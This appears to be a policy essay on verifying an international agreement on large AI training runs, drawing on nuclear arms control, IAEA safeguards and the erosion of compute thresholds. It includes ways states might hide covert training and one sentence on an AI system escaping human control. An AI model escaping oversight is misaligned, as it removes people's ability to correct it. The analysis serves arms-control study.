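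*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in nuclear systems in dangerous ways. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI might make a country feel it has to use its weapons before it loses them. Pimpale expects countries to react before anyone finishes the new satellites or interceptors, by enlarging their arsenals, relying more on launch on warning, or targeting their rivals' AI and chip industries.

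Pruet and colleagues add that a country that is behind has more reason to attack the leader's AI projects if it expects the leader to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. But uncertainty could make attackers more careful. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman argues that AI-made deceptions, such as false images in a satellite feed, could start arms races but also make a first strike less tempting.

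A suspected training run could cause trouble even if it produced nothing useful. Reliable monitoring would help by showing that some suspicions were wrong.

### What nuclear weapons do not deter

A country's nuclear weapons limit what a stronger rival can demand on the matters that country cares about most, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. Winter-Levy points out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet American influence over Russia on such matters is very limited. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, and their influence over North Korea is similarly limited.

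AI would take years to create gaps like these. If two economies started out equal, and one doubled every three years while the other grew by 4 per cent a year, the first would be 15 times as large after about 14 years. Long before then, the faster-growing country could more easily afford a few hundred billion dollars for satellites. Economic dominance could eventually help a country overcome the nuclear forces that had deterred it.

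A country with better AI could also act against a rival in many ways that are too minor, or too hard to trace, to justify nuclear retaliation. It might steal secrets, interfere in politics or repeatedly disrupt the rival's banks. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might even work out roughly what leaders had said in private, without spies or leaks. Winter-Levy replies that states have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear powers with sanctions, cyber attacks and information campaigns. That record is less reassuring about covert influence, because a government won't threaten to retaliate for manipulation it doesn't know about.

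Large cyber attacks would be riskier for the attacker. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons. If a cyber attack did that much damage, the victim might well consider a nuclear response.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some rely on the United States to protect them, but they cannot be sure that an American president would risk American cities for theirs. Small arsenals may also be vulnerable. Rehman raises the possibility that AI could greatly improve tracking and targeting for South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons but already plans for conventional strikes on North Korea's forces. No arsenal would deter an AI system that had escaped human control and did not care about retaliation.

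### Would one missed run still be fatal?

For the United States, Russia and China, failing to detect a single training run would probably not be fatal. The violator would still have to use its model to disarm a rival, and most of the methods proposed so far require years of conspicuous construction. That gives the rival a second chance to detect the threat. If monitors had a 60 per cent chance of finding the run, and an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing the new satellites or interceptors in time, they would miss both only 8 per cent of the time. A country with a large, varied nuclear force could therefore accept a lower chance of detecting the run itself, as long as it watched for such projects and could adapt its forces quickly.

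There would be no second chance if the model led directly to a cyber attack or a breakthrough in analysing existing intelligence, or if AI cut construction time from years to months. A disarming strike by any of these means looks unlikely on current evidence, but that evidence is least useful for judging the case that advocates of a strict standard fear most, in which AI advances very quickly.

Countries without nuclear weapons have more to fear from a rival's lead in AI. A country whose lead is too small to let it disarm China might still be able to coerce Japan, so Japan could reasonably want stricter verification than the United States or China would need for their own survival.

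## Can a limit on quantity restrain a race in quality?

A country could gain a dangerous lead in AI without breaking the agreement to declare large training runs. It would only have to keep each run below the compute threshold and get more capability from the same amount of computation. Governments faced a similar problem when they limited the number of ships and missiles each side could have, because engineers kept improving the permitted ones.

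### Huntington's two kinds of arms race

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished between quantitative races, in which countries build more of the weapons they already have, and qualitative races, in which they replace those weapons with new and more effective kinds. Most races involve some of both, but Huntington expected the two kinds to end differently.

A quantitative race tends to produce a winner, because the country with more resources and determination pulls ahead and its rival rarely catches up. Both sides have to keep moving money and people from civilian to military use, and their governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. Eventually one side gives up, the two sign an agreement, or they go to war. In a qualitative race, each new weapon makes the older ones less valuable, so the country that was behind gets a fresh start. Huntington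 wrote of qualitative superiority that "once achieved it is always lost". He expected qualitative races to keep rivals roughly equal and to be less likely to end in war.

The naval race between Britain and France shows how this works. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France had 45. The French concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line. France then turned to ironclads, and by May 1861 it had built or started 15 of them to Britain's seven. Britain had more industry, though, and by 1866 it was ahead again, by 19 to 13.

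Huntington concluded that governments should limit the number of weapons but not their quality. A limit on numbers would push competition into new weapons, which he thought was the safer kind of race. A ban on long-range missiles, by contrast, might lead both sides to accumulate aircraft and bases.

Huntington's argument depends partly on how long it takes to produce a new weapon. He pointed out that several years usually passed between designing a weapon and producing it in quantity, which gave rivals time to learn about it and start their own programmes. An AI developer, however, can copy a finished model almost at once. Leads in AI have been short in recent years, which fits his prediction, but a secret advance might not give rivals the delay he was counting on.

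### Ships, missiles and tests

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the main naval powers. It set a maximum size for cruisers but did not limit their number, so Britain and the United States competed in cruisers until the London Treaty of 1930. The American and Japanese navies also built aircraft carriers from unfinished hulls that the treaty would otherwise have made them scrap. Carriers proved more important than battleships in the Second World War.

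Huntington thought the Washington agreement succeeded partly because many people, especially in the United States, already believed the battleship was past its peak. Governments might likewise find it easiest to limit large training runs once developers have found other ways to improve their models.

In 1972 the SALT I interim agreement froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and went on to put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles. That made 1,650 warheads in silos that would otherwise have held 550. The Soviet Union could count the silos by satellite, but this could not prevent the increase in warheads, because the agreement allowed it.

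The Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on its own missiles. According to a comment printed with Huntington's essay in a 1987 reprint, this made America's land-based missiles obsolete. The United States had gained a temporary advantage and then become more vulnerable.

Some treaties restrained quality more directly. The ABM Treaty limited the number of interceptors and banned the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Bans on nuclear tests work in a similar way, because weapon designers cannot be fully confident in a new warhead without exploding one. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, so designers continued testing there. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but designers could still test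 some larger weapons at reduced power.

These bans targeted a step that engineers had to take and that outsiders had some chance of observing. A large training run is a similar step, so a compute threshold resembles a limit on nuclear tests more than a cap on missiles. But the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, much faster than the size of a useful nuclear test ever shrank.

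### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later (10²⁶ ÷ 3²). If the threshold were still 10²⁶, a country could train such a model without declaring it, and so could many more companies.

A commonly used estimate, threefold a year, may be too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached similar scores with different amounts of compute. It also found a median reduction of about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.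 MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at its 60-fold estimate by giving some levels of ability more weight than others.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four sources to give the newest estimate, which is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. However, its main source measures the compute needed to run a model, while a treaty threshold would count the compute needed to train one. Epoch AI's range, though wide, is therefore the better guide here.

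The table applies different rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today, using the same chips as in the earlier examples.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Calculations needed after two years | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 10,000 |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 72 days | 2,500 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 1,100 |
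| Tenfold | 10²⁴ | 3 days | 100 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | 3 hours | 4 |

The bottom row's figure of four chips is only a calculation, and so few chips might not have enough memory to train such a model. But even if the number of chips needed fell threefold a year, a covert project would need only a ninth as many after two years.

### Would a cap on compute slow the improvements?

Ho is uneasy about his own estimate that training becomes ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency should have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some improvements help more when a developer uses more compute.

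*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the second explanation. In its experiments, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grew with scale, one of them the switch to transformers. Its experiments were tiny, though, and it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real training runs.

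If this is right, a cap on compute would restrain quality better than the limits on ships and missiles did. Developers who could not build larger clusters would get less from new methods, and a covert project with a small cluster would be especially disadvantaged. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which abilities eventually stop improving once training compute stops growing.

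Better data could still help a small project a lot. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's abilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. A cap on everyone's training would at least prevent developers from training better teachers.

### Gains after the main training run

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI starting from a smaller model and putting more effort into post-training, the further training a model gets after the main run.

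Post-training can offer a way around a threshold with little extra compute. According to one estimate that Ho collected, early reasoning models gained about as much from it on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations might then do as well on those tests as an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, which is twice the threshold.

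A developer can also let a finished model work on each problem for longer. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁵ calculations and a very long attempt takes a thousand times as many. A hundred million long attempts would use 10²⁶ calculations, as many as a training run at the threshold, and add nothing to the training total. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that if dangerous results required this much inference, developers might need large clusters that monitors were already watching. A few long attempts to find a weakness in a rival's network would need far less computation.

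According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some treaty proposals would count only the main training run toward a compute limit, while others would include post-training and inference. Post-training and the compute used to generate training data should both count, or a developer could move much of the work into those categories. Inference is harder to include because ordinary customers use so much of it.

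### The "count-and-cap" objection

The National Institute for Public Policy published a broader criticism in July 2026. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They see it as a general-purpose technology, like an industrial base. The same model might draft a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. (Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, as they disclose.)

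Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China and its allies advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise. They consider a treaty hopeless because they expect China to cheat while the United States complies. Export controls do not need China's consent, which is an advantage if Dodge and Hochberg are right about its intentions.

Their example is a good argument against a treaty that permits AI for legal work but bans it for cyber attacks. It is a weaker argument against an agreement on large training runs, which would apply whatever the model's intended use. They also say that computing time does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet their own policy requires governments to track chips and who rents them. They report that Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese entities sought access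 to restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken export controls as well as a treaty.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments can still verify limits on training by tracking chips. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The parties could change both thresholds as methods improved.

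But if a government lowers the threshold, it has to monitor smaller sites. If the computation needed to train a model falls threefold a year, one that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need only 10²² in about four years. Anyone could then train it without approval unless the parties had lowered the monitoring threshold too. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, this would take two years. Scher and his colleagues accept that if progress continued, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

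### What should the agreement control?

A higher detection probability does not help if the agreement permits the dangerous run. Suppose a covert project needs 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Monitors who catch 99 per cent of undeclared runs above a threshold of 10²⁶ would have no reason to object to it. A threshold of 10²⁵ would work much better, even if they had only a 60 per cent chance of catching such a run.

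Lowering the threshold also gives monitors less time to catch a violation. Under the standard described earlier, they had 30 days to discover a run of twice the threshold, and such a run would take about 58 days on 100,000 chips. If the parties lowered the threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁵, a run of twice that size would take less than a week on the same cluster. Monitors would have to recognise undeclared training within days, or know about clusters of that size before anyone used them.

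One draft treaty discussed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. At a rate of tenfold a year, a threshold that was right after one meeting would be ten times too high by the next. A better rule would lower the threshold automatically every few months unless the parties agreed to keep it where it was. Without that default, a country that benefited from an outdated threshold could refuse to change it.

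No schedule can account for sudden or secret improvements. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Automated research could also increase that rate. In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research kept accelerating even though the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. Tadepalli does not treat that figure as a probability, and the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would slow progress.

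The parties could test models directly to see whether the threshold was still set at the right level. If a declared run of 2 × 10²⁵ calculations produced a model as capable as one that used to take 10²⁶, they would know that the threshold should be cut to about a fifth of its current level. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how secure hardware might let a foreign government test a model without seeing its weights. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state, and that the science of testing models is still immature.

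Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement can yet show what harm an AI model might do. Even if one could, the parties would still need to look for undeclared computing clusters, because inspectors can't test a hidden model.

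Scher and his colleagues would also restrict quality directly through their ban on research, with inspectors checking that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett thinks a secret programme might have trouble recruiting top researchers unnoticed, but warns that this safeguard would largely fail if AI could do the research.

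A ban on research would be much more intrusive than the agreement to declare large runs, and harder to verify than a limit on chips. For an agreement meant to last only a few years, a falling threshold is the better choice, with tests of declared models to show when it should fall faster. The threshold could not keep falling indefinitely. If it started at 10²⁶ and fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10²² after four years, and a single chip could complete a run of that size in 289 days. If it fell threefold a year, the parties would have a little over eight years before they had to restrict research or give up on the threshold.

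## Is stopping new nuclear states a closer comparison than capping superpower arsenals?

New START and the INF Treaty limited countries that already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Governments also try to stop other countries from building their first one, and for this they rely on safeguards, which use inspections and accounting to check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. If a single training run could be decisive, safeguards may be the better model for an AI agreement, because they aim to catch one violation rather than a gradual build-up.

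Panda and McKeon distinguish safeguards from arms control verification, and remark that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often move freely between the two. Safeguards apply within a state, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the country's nuclear energy programme is really civilian. In arms control verification, states judge whether each other's behaviour fits the limits they agreed. This can be very intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

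The agreement to declare large training runs would have features of both. The United States and China would be rivals checking on each other, as under New START, but they would mostly check civilian data centres.

### A first bomb and a first decisive model

An extra 155 warheads would have changed little for Russia, which already had 1,550, but a country that builds its first bomb gains a new capability. Neighbours without nuclear weapons cannot retaliate in kind, and stronger countries have to reconsider invading. The country can also use the bomb to deter attempts to disarm it.

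A first decisive model would have similar effects. A violator would need to succeed only once, so monitors could not wait for a pattern of cheating.

This resemblance holds only if the model is decisive. If capability builds up gradually, a covert run adds to what the violator already has, much as a few more warheads add to an existing arsenal. Safeguards therefore cannot settle the dispute about the stakes, but they do show what governments demanded, and what they got, when they believed that one violation mattered a great deal.

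### One bomb's worth of material

Safeguards aim at timely detection if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that bombs need, and it makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium.)

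How soon inspectors should notice depends on how long the country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The last column gives the general goals from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, but the agency now sets targets for each country.

| Diverted material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
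| The same, in pure chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals were less strict than they look. A country that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished the bomb's parts before the next one, though the conversion times assume that it had secretly prepared everything else and leave out the time needed to assemble them. Even the system for preventing a first bomb did not require near certainty from its accounting. The same IAEA glossary set the detection probability for accounting checks at 90 per cent where inspectors wanted a high level and 20 per cent where a low one would do.

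Inspectors have to check that a country's declarations are correct, meaning the declared material is where it should be, and complete, meaning there is no undeclared material elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses this division as the starting point for its framework. A company that declared a million chips could hide 10,000, enough for the smaller covert cluster in the earlier examples, by misreporting 1 per cent of them. Monitors might catch that by counting the chips at declared sites, but such a count would not reveal an undeclared cluster that the country had built from smuggled chips.

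A violator can use both declared and hidden sites. IAEA analysts map acquisition paths, the steps by which a country could obtain one significant quantity. In one example, the country takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a hidden site. An AI project might take chips from a declared data centre, train a model at a hidden one, and then run copies of it on ordinary commercial machines. Monitors would have a chance to detect the violation at each of the three steps, but only the first two would come before the model existed.

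### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Iraq joined in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited the declared facilities at its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The agency could legally look for undeclared material elsewhere, but in practice it concentrated on what governments declared.

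In 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its nuclear programme to inspection. According to Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams, the first inspectors arrived in May and found that the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings and scattered debris to hide the evidence. But at Tarmiya the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply that did not fit Iraq's claim that it had been making transformers there.

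Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the photographs. Together with other intelligence, these pointed to a method of enriching uranium with giant magnets, which the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. Thorne advised against discounting any possibility. A covert AI project might likewise choose an inefficient method, such as using older chips, if monitors were watching only for the usual one.

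As soon as the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha. The second team tracked these to a military camp, but Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then went unannounced to another camp. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the magnets and other equipment.

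In July Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes as a significant quantity, so this was enough for almost 40 bombs if Iraq could enrich it. Inspectors had missed a large programme, but Iraq had not finished a weapon, and it had secretly produced only six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

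American intelligence had known more than the IAEA. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, recounts in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that on the third night of the air war the United States bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that it knew was producing uranium concentrate. Kelley adds that a large fraction of what the Americans knew about Iraq's weapons programme was available in newspapers and other open publications. Thorne remembered press speculation but no hard information. Either way, the agency had reasons to ask questions before the war, but its routine did not lead inspectors to the hidden sites.

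### Inspection powers after 1991

After its defeat, Iraq had to accept inspections anywhere and at any time, with access to whatever people and documents the inspectors chose. In an interview that the American laboratory PNNL published, one former inspector called these "dream conditions for verification". These conditions still did not guarantee cooperation. When a team seized bomb-design documents in Baghdad, Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for three days and nights.

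The inspections in Iraq eventually worked. According to Kelley, inspectors had thoroughly documented by 2003 that the country no longer had any nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies still invaded. Even excellent monitoring may not satisfy a government that has already decided what to believe or has other reasons for going to war.

In other countries the IAEA's powers grew much less. Its governing board confirmed in the early 1990s that inspectors should check whether declarations were complete, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. But the protocol is voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the countries that cause most concern can decline it.

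The IAEA can also demand a special inspection of a suspicious site. Kelley counts only two cases, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the agency has in effect forfeited the right by not using it. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which let both sides avoid a confrontation. North Korea refused its special inspection, and the IAEA reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given timely warning, but other governments did not manage to use it.

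The American think tank FDD (2021) lists Libya and Taiwan alongside Iraq and North Korea as places that secretly started or advanced weapons programmes despite safeguards designed to catch them. That is a poor record, but it leaves out governments that did not try because they feared discovery.

South Africa is the best example of what inspectors can do with full cooperation. It built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, so it had not violated the treaty. In 1993 it announced what it had done and invited the IAEA to any site connected with the programme. Within six months the inspectors had a reasonably complete picture, but the agency took until 2010 to formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use. If two governments joined an AI agreement after years of unmonitored development, inspectors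 might also need a long time to be confident that they knew everything each government had.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme employed over 50,000 people and produced large stocks of anthrax and smallpox. Soviet scientists prepared some of these agents for delivery by long-range missile.

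The programme came to light only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. By then, Western governments had missed the full extent of this vast violation for 16 years. A second defector, Ken Alibek, went to the United States in 1992.

A secret programme can employ many people for years before one of them defects. If Biopreparat had 50,000 staff throughout, they worked 800,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected. A covert AI project with 1,000 staff would accumulate only 2,000 person-years in two years. The comparison is crude, since the Soviet Union stopped most of its citizens from leaving and many of the staff may not have known the programme's purpose. But it is a reason not to rely on a defector as the main safeguard.

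Scher and colleagues want their AI agreement to make such disclosures easier. They borrow IAEA rules that encourage internal reporting, because they do not think satellites and other national intelligence would find every dangerous violation. They also note that neither the NPT nor safeguards agreements would protect informants from their own governments.

Biopreparat's treaty violation went undetected for 16 years. That was alarming, but the program did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The case is strong evidence that a great power can hide a large project under a treaty without inspections, but weak evidence about how much harm a hidden AI project would do.

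Attempts to add inspections to the convention failed. Experts began studying possible measures in 1991, but in 2001 the United States rejected the resulting proposal. American officials worried about commercial secrets and objected that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", in the words of the US ambassador. That second objection was probably correct, but rejecting the proposal left the convention without even imperfect inspections.

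### Who would inspect the great powers?

Safeguards mainly bind countries that have no nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept them voluntarily, only at selected facilities, and may withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them for particular items, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would have the most to inspect in the two leading countries.

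The United States and China would also be hard to punish for violations. The IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions or authorise force, and both countries have a veto there. Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war, and nobody can impose such terms on either the United States or China.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes an argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The Soviets had seen the American plan of 1946 for international control as a way of preserving American dominance. Weaker countries had their own reasons to accept the NPT's unequal rules, including access to civilian nuclear technology. Washington and Beijing might agree to keep powerful AI away from terrorists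 or smaller states, as the superpowers did with the bomb, but agreeing to limit each other would be harder. Daley makes the related point that some arms control treaties between equals rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. That acceptance may be missing from an AI race that one side thinks it can win permanently.

The consequences of failure differ too. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). None of the eight that followed the United States overturned the world order with its first bomb, partly because existing nuclear powers could deter it. South Africa built bombs and later gave them up. This history is a poor guide to an AI model that would let its owner disarm or dominate everyone else. Anyone who wants near-certain detection for AI has to argue that the first such model would be much worse than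 a new nuclear state's first bomb, and the history of safeguards cannot prove that.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that nuclear safeguards rest on measurable material and that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Chips are a partial substitute because inspectors can count them, but they emit no radiation that would help anyone find them. The computation needed for a given AI ability may also fall tenfold a year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If that amount fell at the same rate, a significant quantity of plutonium would shrink from 8 kilograms to 80 grams in two years.

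Safeguards are therefore the closer comparison for what monitors would have to find, but superpower treaties are closer for how two governments could agree to look for it. An AI agreement could adopt safeguards' focus on a single violation, their deadlines based on how quickly a violator could use its gains, and their search for undeclared sites. It would also have to adopt New START's principle that each side accepts the same inspections it demands.

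### Do more dangerous weapons get stricter verification?

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University, scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The scores are based on six things: how many verification mechanisms an agreement has, how much access inspectors get, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them, whether the agreement provides for the use of satellites and other national intelligence, and how many stages of a weapon's life it covers.

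Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. But the individual scores do not follow danger closely.

| Agreement | What it did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 58.7 |
| New START | Limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Banned a class of land-based missiles | 53.7 |
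| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Restricted Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | Allowed unarmed observation flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Banned biological weapons | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Kept Antarctica free of military activity | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Banned nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.8 |

The three highest scores belong to treaties between superpowers, where one hidden weapon mattered least. The Iran deal, which aimed to prevent a first bomb, scored lower. Wan and colleagues attribute this pattern to politics, because Washington and Moscow had equal incentive and equal ability to demand rigorous verification from each other. Their explanation is encouraging for a US–China agreement, provided neither country thinks it is far ahead in AI.

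The scores deserve only modest trust. They come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. Mechanisms and access count double, while automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life count one and a half times. Independent inspectors and national intelligence count for less, which lowers the scores of agreements like the Iran deal that rely on the IAEA.

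A hypothetical example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose one treaty scores 80 on each of the four heavily weighted items and 20 on the other two, and a second treaty has the reverse scores. With equal weights, the first averages 60 and the second 40. If the two lighter items have a weight of one each, the study's weights change those averages to 67 and 33. The gap grows by about 13 points, almost as much as the difference between high-risk and low-risk agreements. The researchers provide a tool that lets readers try other weights.

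The scores also measure what a treaty allows rather than how well it works. New START scores 56.8 even though Russia had stopped inspections by August 2022. The study is useful evidence that governments have not consistently matched verification to danger, but it does not show what detection probability an AI agreement would need.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a companion analysis from the same event, covers 128 treaties signed between 1817 and 2021. Wan, Tefera and colleagues find that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They think such agreements require both sides to trust each other at a moment when both feel highly vulnerable.

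### Which IAEA methods could work for AI?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which of the IAEA's methods would transfer to AI, setting aside the argument over whether AI needs its own IAEA. The agency reviews each country roughly once a year, using what the government reports, what inspectors find, and other information such as news, trade data and tips from other states. Its analysts compare these sources, so a false declaration has to fit all the other evidence to go undetected. Krawec covers 24 tools from this process, three of them in detail.

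The IAEA's database of public information is the easiest to copy. The agency searches automatically for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology, and analysts check and label the results. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. It could be more useful than it sounds if Kelley is right about how much newspapers had reported about Iraq's programme.

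Krawec rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible, since they already publish some information about their models, but gives a low rating to a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, because it would require an international body with the power to demand it. Yet the inventory would do the most to expose missing chips, since a government could keep a covert project out of the news and would be unlikely to report it voluntarily.

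### The case against nuclear analogies

Some critics think AI governance should not draw on nuclear history at all. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues, much as Dodge and Hochberg do, that a general-purpose technology like AI is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to be useful. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists further objections: AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, governments disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and unpredictable.

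Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that nuclear weapons and AI cause harm in different ways. A president can order a nuclear strike that kills millions within half an hour, whereas the head of an AI company can release a model that other people later use to cause harm. An agreement limited to detecting hidden training would not address a declared model that its developer lawfully releases. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider governing AI at home more urgent than building international frameworks.

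Taking the comparison too literally is also dangerous. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack may reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. Panda and McKeon also caution against planning around the worst case. A government that treats every unexplained data centre as a possible first bomb may provoke the race it wants to avoid.

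Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and because nuclear strategists have already worked out concepts for describing how rivals behave when the stakes are high. This is a good reason to study safeguards, but not to copy them.

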